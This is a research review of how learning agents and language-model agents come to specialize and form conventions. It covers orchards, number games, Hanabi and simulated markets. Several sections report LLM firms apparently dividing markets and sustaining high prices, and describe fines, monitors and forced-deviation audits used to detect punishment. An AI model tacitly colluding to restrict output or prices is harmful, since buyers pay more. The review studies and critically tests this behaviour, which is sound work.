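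In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them tended to work on the same stretch of river. The extra cleaner therefore added few apples for the others to pick.

Radke and colleagues explain both results with a simple model. Visiting one place earns nothing but makes a reward available at another, so a lone agent is slow to learn that the first visit is useful. If a teammate is collecting rewards at the second place, an agent visiting the first receives a share of them, which encourages it to continue. In a simulation with two additional empty places, lone agents earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and pairs earned 66.5%.

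But a larger team also makes each agent's own contribution harder to detect. An apple is worth half a point to each member of a pair and a sixth of a point to each member of a team of six. Each member of the larger team also receives a share of the points the other five earn, so it can learn little from its reward about whether its own last action was useful.

Radke and colleagues measured specialization by how predictable each agent's actions were, and agents in pairs were the most predictable. That measure can't show whether agents took different roles, since six agents that always clean would be predictable too. The maps of where each agent earned its rewards are better evidence that the agents divided the work.

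#### Seven language models in the same game

The seven agents in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* all ran the same small language model. The model's original weights stayed fixed, and training changed only each agent's own *adapter*, a small set of added weights. At each decision, an agent chose from a menu of currently possible actions, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and an ordinary program carried out the movements. The agents ended up as three eaters, three cleaners and one that hardly moved.

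Each of the seven agents received the team's total number of apples as its reward, so training reinforced a cleaner's behaviour whenever the team did well, even if the cleaner ate nothing. If each agent had been rewarded only for its own apples, a cleaner that ate none would have had a strong incentive to stop cleaning.

The researchers then removed parts of the design:

| Design | Average apples per episode | Behaviour |
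|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters, menu of actions | 93.3 | Cleaners and eaters |
| One shared adapter, menu of actions | 0.1 | All agents behave alike |
| Separate adapters, actions written freely | 59.7 | All eat, with no lasting roles |
| No training, menu of actions | 0 | No apples grow or none are eaten |

With a shared adapter, the team occasionally reached about 55 apples in a round but soon fell back. When training pushed the adapter towards cleaning or eating, it pushed all seven agents the same way. In Commons Harvest, which doesn't require different roles, the team did almost as well with a shared adapter as with separate ones, collecting 90 apples compared with 96. This makes it unlikely that a single adapter was too small to learn.

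Separate adapters alone weren't enough, though. When agents wrote their actions freely instead of choosing from a menu, all seven ate apples, and the biggest eater changed from episode to episode. The researchers suggest that a short menu makes it easier for each agent to settle on one kind of action.

The evidence for the roles is thin. The researchers checked them in only one training run, and each design in the table was also trained only once. The three eaters' counts, about 57 to 60 apples each, add up to about 175. That is nearly twice the team's average, so the counts can't be typical of an episode.

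#### Unequal work without a division of labour

The same method produced an uneven division of work in an Overcooked kitchen where each cook could reach everything. One agent spent 69% of its choices on loading onions, while the other waited 72% of the time. When each was placed in the kitchen alone, they delivered four and two soups, so each had learned the whole job. In a second kitchen, where the cooks had to pass ingredients across a counter, the pair delivered 7.6 soups on average and neither could deliver any alone.

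The paper describes the first pair as one worker and one idler. That may understate the second agent's contribution, since the pair averaged 6.8 soups together and the better cook delivered only four alone. But the difference between the kitchens shows why removing a partner is useful. Two agents can do very different things without depending on each other, and action counts alone wouldn't show that.

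### Larger groups and individual rewards

Radke and colleagues found that roles became less distinct in larger teams when agents shared the reward equally. Gasparrini and colleagues found the opposite when agents received individual rewards. Their agents had two tasks, carrying objects from a first area to a second and carrying them from the second to a third. Teams of two shared both tasks almost equally, while teams of six specialized more.

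The difference may arise because an individually rewarded agent can learn from its own deliveries however many others are present. More agents also mean more competition for the same objects, so an agent may do better by concentrating on the less crowded task. However, the two games differ in many other ways, and Gasparrini and colleagues illustrate each group size with a single simulation. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to vary it within one game and keep everything else the same.

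The results also depended on how agents explored. Under one learning algorithm, all agents reduced their random actions on the same schedule, so they became predictable at the same time. The group's total reward then dropped until they found a new balance. Under another algorithm, each agent's randomness depended on its own policy, which made training more stable and the link between group size and specialization clearer.

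*Learning to Lead Themselves* (Kamthan, 2025), a small study, trained three agents to cover three landmarks and gave them all the same penalty if any landmark had no agent close to it. Each agent had its own policy, but the part of each agent that estimated future rewards received information about the whole environment during training. The agents covered all three landmarks in 91% of episodes, compared with the 22% expected if each had picked a landmark at random.

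The agents could see each other and may have gone to whichever landmark was free, so the result doesn't establish a lasting division. A map of their movements showed broad coverage without complete separation. The learning times are also hard to reconcile. Kamthan reports that success rose from 45% to 85% within 25 episodes, but says agents in a longer run acted almost randomly for the first 200.

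### When only the winner learns

*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) makes the stronger claim that competition alone is enough to produce specialists. Eight learners made predictions in six domains, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and taxi traffic. Conditions changed from round to round, so that a market, for example, could be rising, falling, flat or volatile. Each learner chose one of five prediction methods, and the learner with the best result won the round.

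Only the winner learned. It became more likely to use the same method under the same condition, and its *affinity* for that condition increased. Li's specialization index is 0 if a learner's affinities are equal for all conditions and 1 if all its affinity is for one condition.

In the main version, a learner also received a bonus under its favourite condition, which made it more likely to win there again. The index averaged 0.75 with the bonus, 0.33 without it and 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. Li concludes that competition causes specialization and that the bonus only speeds it up. The paper says that the index exceeds 0.30 in every domain without the bonus, but it reports 0.256 for solar power and 0.294 for traffic.

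Much of the separation is built into the learning rule, which updates only the winner of each round. Suppose one learner wins a round in a volatile market by luck. It gets better at volatile markets, while the other seven learn nothing, not even that their methods failed. The winner is then more likely to win the next volatile round and extend its lead. If every learner updated after every round, all eight could discover the same good method. Li calls the winner-only rule a structural necessity and expects softer competition to weaken the effect, so the finding is narrower than "competition alone" suggests.

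Without the bonus, affinity doesn't affect what a learner does and is only a weighted record of the conditions in which the learner has won. The index can therefore rise just because one condition is more common than the others. By a rough calculation from Li's update rule, a learner that won at random would end up with an index of about 0.36 if one of four conditions made up 90% of rounds. The random baseline doesn't seem to account for this, because it is 0.132 in all five domains with four conditions, regardless of how common each condition is.

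The index also doesn't show whether different learners chose different conditions, since all eight would score highly even if they all specialized in rising markets. Li's count of methods is better evidence of variety. On average, the specialists in a population together used 87% of the available methods.

These populations predicted 26.5% better than learners that all used the single best method. But one learner could achieve the same benefit by switching methods when conditions changed, and Li lists the lack of a comparison with such a learner as a limitation. Another useful test would let all eight learn from every round, with the competition otherwise unchanged. If they still specialized, the case that competition causes specialization would be much stronger.

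### Language-model agents that cannot talk

Language models can also adjust to each other without any training, by responding to the history in their prompts. Riedl (2025) tested this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many others there are.

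Identical agents are at a disadvantage in this game. Suppose the target is 237 and all ten agents guess 24. The total is 240, which is too high, so they all lower their guesses to 23 and the total becomes 230. As long as all ten guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten and can never reach 237. The group needs some agents to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a *persona*, with a name, occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl then tested whether agents within a group differed consistently in their guesses, or in how their guesses changed over time.

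When agents were given only the rules, any differences between them came from random variation in the model's output and didn't develop into stable roles. Adding personas produced lasting differences, and the extra instruction strengthened those differences. Riedl suggests that agents used the shared history of feedback to anticipate each other, and that this reinforced small differences between their personas.

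The condition without personas comes closest to testing whether agents divide tasks spontaneously, and it produced no lasting division. In the other two conditions, the experimenter supplied the initial differences between agents. All ten agents had the same goal, so the experiment can't show whether agents with competing goals would take on different roles.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so more distinct roles didn't clearly make the GPT-4.1 groups more successful. However, Riedl found that groups performed better when their agents were both aligned with the common goal and complementary to each other. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarizes this as performance improving "only when both are present". This overstates the evidence, because the link is statistical and, as Riedl notes, alignment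 and complementary behaviour can develop alongside success.

Results for other models were mixed. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 showed more differentiation and higher success rates with personas or the extra instruction. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept alternating between totals that were too high and too low. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own search strategy with feedback that also depended on the other agents.

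## Experiments with AI agents in simulated markets

The language models in Riedl's number game shared one goal, and without personas they took on no lasting roles. Pairs of language models running rival firms, which have opposing goals, have nevertheless divided a market so completely that each became the only seller of one product.

### Two copies of a model, two products

Lin and colleagues found this in the market with costs of 40 and 50, where two copies of one model ran the firms without exchanging messages. Each game lasted 50 rounds, but the firms didn't know when it would end. Every round, each firm received recent market data and its two files of private notes from the round before, one for plans and one for insights. It then chose how much of each product to make and rewrote the notes.

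The representative run with an HHI of 1.0 for both products used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Consumer surplus in that run was 0.73 of its competitive level, compared with 0.67 under a perfect cartel in which each firm makes only its cheaper product. If output was the same for both products, the agents made about 62 units of each and sold them for about 69 each, while the cartel would have made 60 of each and charged 70.

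The first version of the paper, in 2024, used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. For the May 2025 revision, the researchers compared GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Many of these models divided the market, but only a few also limited output enough to harm buyers.

GPT-4.1 also divided the market in a run with costs of 49 and 50, where the cost difference explains almost none of the division. Under competition, the higher-cost firm would still make about 33 units of a product and its rival about 35, for an HHI of 0.50.

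### Was it collusion?

Lin and colleagues base their argument on what firms did after the split. According to their main text, firms never went back to a product they had left, although doing so would have raised their short-run profits. The researchers infer that each agent expected its rival to retaliate. In the representative run, a firm with a cost of 50 could have earned about 176 more in that round by supplying about 19 units of its rival's product. The prompt even advised firms to test changes of 15 to 20 units. The agents did pass up a profit, so something must have kept them from entering each other's products.

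Fear of retaliation may not be what kept the firms from returning to products they had abandoned. The researchers never made a firm return to one to see how its rival would react. In one of the notes they reprint, a firm run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet considers going back to product A because its rival has cut output there, and doubts that complete specialization is best in the long run.

The wording of the prompt is another possible cause. Lin and colleagues told each firm that making very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified if it raised profits. They also described the task as allocating resources between two products, and warned of losses if total output went above 100 units. Below that limit, the products don't compete for resources, since making more of A doesn't change the profit on B. But an agent that saw the task as splitting a budget would put most of it into its cheaper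 product, whatever it thought about its rival.

Some firms may have left a product because it was losing money. One GPT-4.1 firm wrote that leaving product B made sense when total supply pushed the price below cost. The cost is 50, so this happens only when supply exceeds 100 units, far above the competitive output of 73. Leaving a glutted market is ordinary competitive behaviour, so only the firm's failure to return after the glut needs explaining.

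Prices can be low even when agents divide a market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, report that agents in the 2024 version frequently settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Together the two firms made 85 units of each product, so the price would have been 57.5 instead of the competitive 63.3. The HHI for this pattern is 0.89, yet consumer surplus is about a third higher than under competition. A firm with a cost of 50 could earn at most 50 a round by entering a product of which its rival makes 80 units, so it has reason to stay mostly out even without a threat.

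The number of runs was also small. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times for each combination of costs and *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Concentration was significantly above the competitive level, but their test resampled the 50 rounds within a run, so it can show that a given run was concentrated but not how often new runs would be.

There is good evidence that the agents divided the markets, but incomplete evidence of collusion. The result that is hardest to explain without some form of mutual restraint comes from a single run, with costs of 49 and 50.

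### Other models and other prompts

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published a larger replication with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, 15 times per pairing. Their prompt template leaves out the remark about making none of a product, but still mentions an "allocation strategy" and limits each firm to 100 units in total. Half of the 90 runs without rules against collusion ended in what they call severe collusion, so the remark wasn't necessary for a split.

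The researchers sorted runs into five tiers, from 0 to 4, by how far concentration and specialization exceeded the competitive level. With the original costs, a run reaches the top tier, "severe collusion", if just one firm puts more than about 84% of its output into one product. "Severe division" would be a more accurate name, because the definition doesn't include prices. The pattern of 80 and 5 units would count as severe collusion even though buyers do better than under competition.

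The firms didn't need to run the same model either. The average tier was 2.8 to 3.2 for the three same-model pairings and 2.9 to 3.6 for the three mixed ones. A division can therefore form between models trained separately by different companies, as long as they have a few dozen rounds to react to each other.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found something similar for prices. Four firms sold competing products for 200 periods, each run by one of four inexpensive models. The study tested every possible market with one model running all four firms, two models running two firms each, or four models running one firm each. Markets run entirely by Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT-5 nano captured none, because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixed markets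 as a group were not significantly less collusive than same-model markets; only the market with one firm per model was.

The agents' instructions may matter more than how the agents are paired. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two firms run by Google's Gemini compete in a two-product market under two sets of instructions. The aggressive instructions were to dominate the market, use aggressive tactics and capture market share, while the neutral ones were to make efficient decisions and balance supply and demand. The firms split the products completely after two rounds under the neutral instructions, but had only partly specialized after five under the aggressive ones.

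Jain and Kiran suggest that language about efficiency makes a split look like the obvious solution, but the two prompts also set different goals. A firm told to capture market share has a reason to enter its rival's product market even when that is unprofitable, so we would expect it to divide the market more slowly. The experiment covered one model family and ten rounds per prompt, and Jain and Kiran don't report how many times they ran it. Two rounds leave agents hardly any time to learn that a rival retaliates. If the quick split is typical, the agents either worked it out in advance or were not considering retaliation.

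### A written ban and enforced fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested two ways of preventing division, again with 90 runs each. In one condition, they added a notice to the prompt that prohibited collusion and output restriction and explicitly banned specializing in some products while leaving others to competitors. In the other, a separate program monitored the market and penalized firms for sustained concentration or specialization.

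| Condition | Runs in the top tier | Average tier | HHI above competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 | 49% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 | 42% |
| Enforced sanctions | 5.6% | 1.82 | 18% |

The ban did not reliably help. Its average effect was small, but the average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. The ban may have been hard to follow partly because the same notice instructed firms to maximize their own profit independently. A firm with unequal costs that does so will specialize to some extent anyway, and the notice set no limit on how much specialization was allowed.

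Sanctions began with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit. The program could also suspend a firm from the market for several rounds. The fines are large compared with what firms gain by dividing the market. With costs of 40 and 50, full division earns a firm 1,800 a round, 356 more than competition. The lowest fine would take 630 of the 1,800, so division earns less than competition on average once the chance of a fine is above about 57%. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction.

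The fall from 50% to 5.6% shows that language models respond to fines on concentration, but not that buyers gained, because the program punished the same quantities that the researchers used to measure success. Two firms that had never colluded, and specialized only because of their costs, would also have spread their production to avoid a fine. Firms under sanctions also received a notice every round with their current status and advice to diversify. Since no condition combined these notices with zero fines, the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. Profits were lower under sanctions, but part of that drop is the fines themselves.

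### How biased learning can keep rivals apart

Learning algorithms can also stop competing even when they don't predict punishment for competing, because their estimates of what it would earn are wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analysed this effect for a large class of algorithms, including Q-learning, which the agents in the orchard also used. A Q-learning agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value.

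In one of their examples, two firms with no costs each charge either 0.5 or 2. Buyers go to the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and demand is 3 minus the lower price. Each firm earns:

| | Rival charges 0.5 | Rival charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Charge 2 | 0 | 1 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does. Even so, two Q-learners can spend most of their time at the high price, in a cycle like this:

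1. Both firms charge 2 and earn 1 each.
2. Occasional experiments with the low price earn 1.25. One firm's estimate for the low price rises above its estimate for the high price, and it switches.
3. The other firm now earns nothing at the high price. Its estimate for that price drops until the low price looks better, and it switches too.
4. With both charging 0.5, each earns only 0.625, so the estimates for the low price fall. The firms now rarely try the high price, and their estimates for it stay near the values from before.
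5. Once the low price looks worse than the high one, both firms go back to charging 2 at almost the same time.

These algorithms have no memory of what the rival did, so they can't follow a strategy of punishing it, even though their behavior looks like a price war followed by forgiveness. Banchio and Mantegazza call the effect *spontaneous coupling*. It occurs because each algorithm updates its estimates at different speeds, learning a lot about the action it is taking and very little about the other actions.

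High prices do not return if each firm also works out what the other price would have earned. During a phase of low prices, it then learns that charging 2 would have earned nothing, so it has no reason to go back. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms that update their estimates for all actions equally fast learn the dominant action, the one that is best whatever others do. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes simulations by the economist John Asker and two colleagues that fit this result. Their algorithms kept prices near the monopoly level when they learned only from actions they took, but priced competitively when they also used the profits they would have made from other actions.

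#### Keywords, customers and auctions

The same bias can divide a market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers bidding on three search keywords, one for each advertiser's brand and one neutral. Each advertiser gets a click every time it shows an ad on its own keyword, 60% of the time on the neutral keyword and 20% of the time on its rival's. A Q-learner chooses which keywords to bid on and bids what a click is worth to the advertiser. Bidding on all three is the dominant action because an advertiser never loses money by winning an auction.

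In more than half of 50 simulations, both advertisers learned to bid on every keyword. In 18, each learned to bid only on its own keyword and the neutral one, which raised their expected profit from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. An advertiser that also bids on its rival's keyword gains only about 0.03 a round, while the rival loses about 0.33. An algorithm that seldom experiments can easily miss such a small gain.

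When an advertiser does discover it, the rival's profit collapses, and the rival starts bidding on all keywords. Both then earn less, but their estimates of what the split earns stay high, and they eventually return to it together. The split is therefore not perfectly stable, and neither advertiser deliberately defends it.

Algorithms can also divide customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024, latest version August 2026), Xu, Zhang and Zhao studied Q-learners that label each arriving customer and set a price for that label. When two firms used the same labels, each monopolized some groups of customers at high prices, and the two competed hard for the rest. This happened even when the labels were unrelated to what customers would pay. When the labels were informative about this, the firms tended to collude over the customers willing to pay most.

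In the main version of this experiment, an algorithm receives only the customer's label, not its rival's past prices, so it cannot detect an intrusion and respond to it. Xu and colleagues attribute the collusion to the updating rule, which adds the estimated value of the next customer's group to the profit from the current one, so high profits in one group also raise the estimates for others. They also found less collusion overall when they divided customers into more groups, though one might expect the opposite from theories in which contact across many markets helps firms collude.

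In auctions, two bidders can instead take turns winning, which Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz call *bid rotation* in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022). They acknowledge doubts about how bidders could settle on odd and even rounds without talking, and suggest a simpler rule in which both compete in the first auction and the winner of each auction lets the other win the next. Bid rotation keeps prices low for the bidders, but neither has a permanent share of the lots, so it is not a partition.

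### Forcing a firm to cheat

High prices or a clean split can thus come from fear of punishment or from a mistake in learning. To tell these apart, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, developed an audit that makes a firm cheat and observes what its rival does. In a market where two firms set prices, it works as follows:

1. Save a running market, including the agents' past prices and notes.
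2. Make a copy that will use the same random draws, so that any later difference comes from the intervention.
3. In the copy, force one firm to cut its price for one period. If both firms charge 1.81, a 10% cut means charging 1.63.
4. Let both versions continue and compare the rival's prices. A rival that charges 1.81 in the original and 1.63 in the copy has matched the cut in full, which gives a response of 1.
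5. Compare the cheating firm's profits in the two versions over the next several periods.

In this market, a firm that cares only about its current profit also lowers its price when its rival does, by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a price cut as punishment only if it is larger than that and cheating is unprofitable. As a check, they applied the audit to language models instructed to punish, and it generally detected them.

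The table shows results for the pricing game. Profit is scaled so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the cartel level. The forced price cut was 10%, except for the Q-learners, where the cheating firm charged its most profitable price for that period.

| Agents | Profit | Response to the cut | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Small language model trained against itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | No clear effect |
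| Same model trained against a rival that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Same model trained against a rival that often undercuts | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, prompted without training | 0.27 | 1.01 | No clear effect |

The third and fourth rows matter most for interpreting experiments like that of Lin and colleagues. After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost in nearly every period and earned the same cartel-level profits. But the model in the third row had learned only not to undercut, because its training rival would have matched the cut. It had never faced a rival that cut first, and it did not respond when its copy did so. The model in the fourth row had learned to match cuts, so each copy deterred the other from undercutting.

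Even that enforcement was weak. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. The model never learned to start the price war that would have stopped its training rival from cheating, mostly because it almost never tried one.

In a second game, in which agents traded an asset, Q-learners also came close to the cartel outcome, but they never reacted when a rival cheated, and cheating was profitable. Random price movements had made aggressive trades look bad early on, so the learners stopped making them. As in Banchio and Mantegazza's examples, the outcome became competitive when the algorithms also learned from trades they hadn't made.

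Of nine prompted models in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. None of the prompted models punished in the trading game unless instructed to. Several pricing agents wrote about price wars or retaliation in their notes but never retaliated. Such notes are therefore weaker evidence of collusion in the two-product market, where one GPT-4.1 firm wrote that it should watch for "sudden retaliation". Similarly, in Lee's pricing experiment, the model that kept prices highest responded to a new undercut only about one time in five once a market had settled.

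The audit would miss a firm that punishes only large or repeated cheating. Tran and Yu also trained only small models and tested few of the strongest prompted models.

#### Electricity generators

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) also used forced deviations. AI agents learned how much to charge for power from four generators at different points of a small network. The researchers created 18 markets by varying demand, cost differences and whether the power lines had limited capacity. Prices were far above cost mainly when the lines were limited, because customers behind a full line can't buy from a cheaper generator elsewhere. Limited lines, like high transport costs, can protect a firm's home territory without collusion.

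Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three suspicious markets for closer study. In each, they forced one generator to keep making the bid that maximized its immediate profit. In the two markets with low demand, some or all of the other generators lowered their bids, which cut the deviator's profit, and later raised them again. In the third, which had medium demand, the other generators did not respond this way, and the deviator kept its gain. The researchers conclude that the results in the first two markets are consistent with tacit collusion, and that the third reflects the market power the network gives each generator.

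The researchers then retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no concern for future profit. In the two low-demand markets, the punishment disappeared but bids didn't generally fall, so even there, punishment was not the only thing keeping prices up. The researchers had picked all three markets because the markets looked suspicious, so the results are little evidence of how common collusion is among such agents.

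### What a test of market division would look like

No one appears to have published an equivalent audit of a market division. Researchers could adapt the price audit to the two-product market by forcing a firm to return to the product it has abandoned.

Suppose firm 1 has settled on 60 units of product A and firm 2 on 60 units of B. A researcher copies the market, with all histories and notes, and in the copy makes firm 2 produce 20 units of A for one round on top of its usual output. Firm 2 earns an extra 200. What matters is how firm 1 changes its output in the next round, compared with the original:

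| Firm 1's next move | Effect on firm 2 over both rounds | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +200 | Firm 1 doesn't defend the division |
| Cuts A from 60 to 50 | +200 | Firm 1 makes room for the entrant |
| Makes 20 units of B | −400 | Firm 1 retaliates |

In the last case, the price of B falls from 70 to 60, and firm 2 loses 10 on each of its 60 units. Retaliation would also be easier to recognize here than in a pricing game. A firm that looks only at current profit matches part of a rival's price cut, which can be mistaken for punishment. When firms choose quantities, such a firm reduces its output when a rival enters. If firm 1 instead makes more of A after the entry, or starts making B when it doesn't in the original, that alone suggests retaliation.

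One round of forced entry may not be enough. Firm 1 could flood product A to drive firm 2 out, but this would hurt firm 2 only if it were still selling A. A single round would also barely affect slow learners. With the low learning rate that Banchio and Mantegazza used in one of their keyword simulations, one bad round moves an estimate by half a percent of the difference between the old estimate and the new result, while a long intrusion leads the rival to bid on every keyword. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with entries of different sizes and lengths.

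A second experiment could show what keeps firm 2 out of product A. The researcher would replace firm 1 with a program that makes 60 units of A and none of B whatever happens. Firm 2 could then earn an extra 200 every round by entering A, and firm 1 would never respond. If an agent discovers this but stays out of A when it faces another agent, it is probably reacting to what it expects its rival to do. If it never enters A even against the program, then the prompt, a habit or too little experimentation is enough to explain the division.

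## How conventions form in training, and whether they hold between agents trained apart

A firm that stays out of its rival's product market may have learned to do so with that particular rival. Whether the habit holds with a new rival depends partly on how it formed.

### How an accident becomes a convention

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six agents on a version of the hawk-dove game. Each agent had its own neural network. In every episode the agents met in random pairs, and each saw only which opponent it was facing. A hawk facing a dove got 5, and the dove lost 2. Two doves got nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each.

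In the equilibrium where both agents mix, each plays hawk 5/13 of the time (about 38%). If one plays hawk more often than that, the other does better by playing dove. If agent 1 happens to play hawk in several early meetings while agent 2 plays dove, agent 1 earns 5 each time, so it plays hawk against agent 2 more often. Agent 2 now usually loses 10 when it plays hawk, so it plays dove more often, which makes hawk safer for agent 1. Eventually agent 1 nearly always plays hawk against agent 2, while agent 2 nearly always plays dove.

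Under this convention, agent 2 loses 2 in every meeting, whereas it would have lost 0.77 on average if both agents had kept mixing. But it can't gain by breaking the convention, because it would lose 10 if it played hawk against agent 1.

Six agents form 15 pairs, and either agent in a pair can dominate the other, so there are $2^{15}=32{,}768$ possible dominance patterns. The 300 groups that Rachum and colleagues trained settled on 248 different ones, and no pattern appeared in more than three groups. In 231 of the 248, the agents formed a single ranking from top to bottom. The other 17 contained cycles, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

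Chance seems to have decided the rankings. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways. If each of the 17 patterns with cycles appeared once, the other 283 groups formed rankings. Drawing 283 rankings at random from the 720 would give about 234 different ones on average, which is very close to the actual number, 231. One group's ranking is therefore almost no help in predicting another's.

Dominance also depended on the agents recognising each other. The more often the researchers replaced the opponent's identity with a random number, the weaker dominance became. In preliminary tests with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another, so the stability of these conventions may depend on how slowly the agents learn.

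### Conventions that go against agents' preferences

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied 24 agents with different tastes in a world with 685 berry plants in five colours. An agent earned a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and it could replant unripe berries in a different colour. Berries ripened much faster when more of the plants had the same colour, so every agent gained if the group agreed on one. Unlike a division, agreeing on a colour requires agents to do the same thing, but in both cases they adapt to what others already do.

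In one long run, 11 agents preferred red, and the other three groups had five, four and four members. Each group first planted its preferred colour, but later the blue group and then the yellow group began to plant red. With four groups of six, the population made little progress towards any colour.

A convention can also persist when no agent prefers it. Agents that started in a world with only yellow berries left it that way, even when all 24 preferred red. An all-red world would have given them twice the reward per berry, but an agent that replanted alone would have lost eating time and made berries ripen more slowly.

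Köster and colleagues describe this kind of learning as habit. The agents repeat actions that have been rewarded and do not plan using a model of the game. Such habits are slow to change. In one test, the researchers drew the 24 players for each episode at random from 12 networks, so the most popular favourite colour could change from one episode to the next. The agents did not learn to adjust to the draw.

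### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can also form conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one model meet in random pairs and each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both members of a pair gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt did not mention a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter after about 15 rounds.

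These agents had much more information than those in Riedl's number game. Each saw what its partner had chosen, and its prompt listed its last five meetings. In a version with only the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 70B repeated a choice that had just matched 99% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97% of the time.

Chance determined the dominance rankings, but the groups' choice of letter was biased. Llama 3.1 agents began by choosing M 51% of the time, which is not significantly different from half, so testing a single agent without any history would not have revealed the bias. By their third meeting they chose M 56% of the time, and groups then tended to settle on it. The bias came from how the agents reacted to experience. After two mismatches in which it had played M and then Q, an agent chose M 85% of the time. After two mismatches in which it had played Q and then M, it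 chose Q only 45% of the time.

### When two training runs meet

Four agents can divide four roles among themselves, one each, in $4\times3\times2\times1=24$ ways, and $n$ agents can divide $n$ roles in $n!$ ways. Two training runs that break ties at random therefore choose the same assignment with probability $1/n!$, which is 1/2 for two roles, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four.

A mixed team can still work when the runs disagree, as long as its agents fill every role. If two of the four agents come from each run, the second pair has to fill the two roles the first pair leaves open. The second pair is equally likely to fill any of the six possible pairs of roles, so this happens one time in six, and on average the team fills three of the four roles. If all four agents come from different runs, they fill every role with probability $24/4^4$, or about 9%.

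When foragers with fixed habits are paired across separate runs, half of the pairs always go to different patches, and each forager earns ten units per day. The other half share a patch every day, and each forager earns five. The average is 7.5, the same as for foragers that flip coins. Researchers therefore need the scores of individual pairs, not just the average, to distinguish clashing habits from random behaviour.

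### Training agents to avoid arbitrary choices

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested how well separately trained agents play together in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The researchers trained 12 agents with different random starts and four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 when playing with the partners they trained with (self-play) and 2.52 when paired with agents from other runs (cross-play). One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

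Their remedy, *other-play*, makes such private codes useless during training. In each episode, every agent sees the game with its interchangeable parts (in Hanabi, the card colours) relabelled at random. One agent may see blue where its partner sees red, so a code that depends on blue fails, and the agents have to find a strategy that works without such a code.

In a simpler game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They get a reward only if they choose the same lever, and the reward is 0.9 for one of the levers and 1 for each of the other nine. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine better levers, but two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine. Other-play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can identify without a label.

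In Hanabi, other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable, without other-play, raised it to 17.65, and the two methods together reached 22.07. So part of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed when agents relied more on information in the game itself. Twenty people each played one game with an agent trained by both methods, averaging 15.75 points, and one with an earlier self-play agent, averaging 9.15.

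Relabelling can't remove every arbitrary choice. One other-play agent in Hanabi used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping colours doesn't affect this code, but a new partner still won't know it. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that this problem is general, because other-play can have several best solutions that don't work together. They proved that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal version of the problem, but noted that the original aim was to coordinate without arbitrary tie-breaking.

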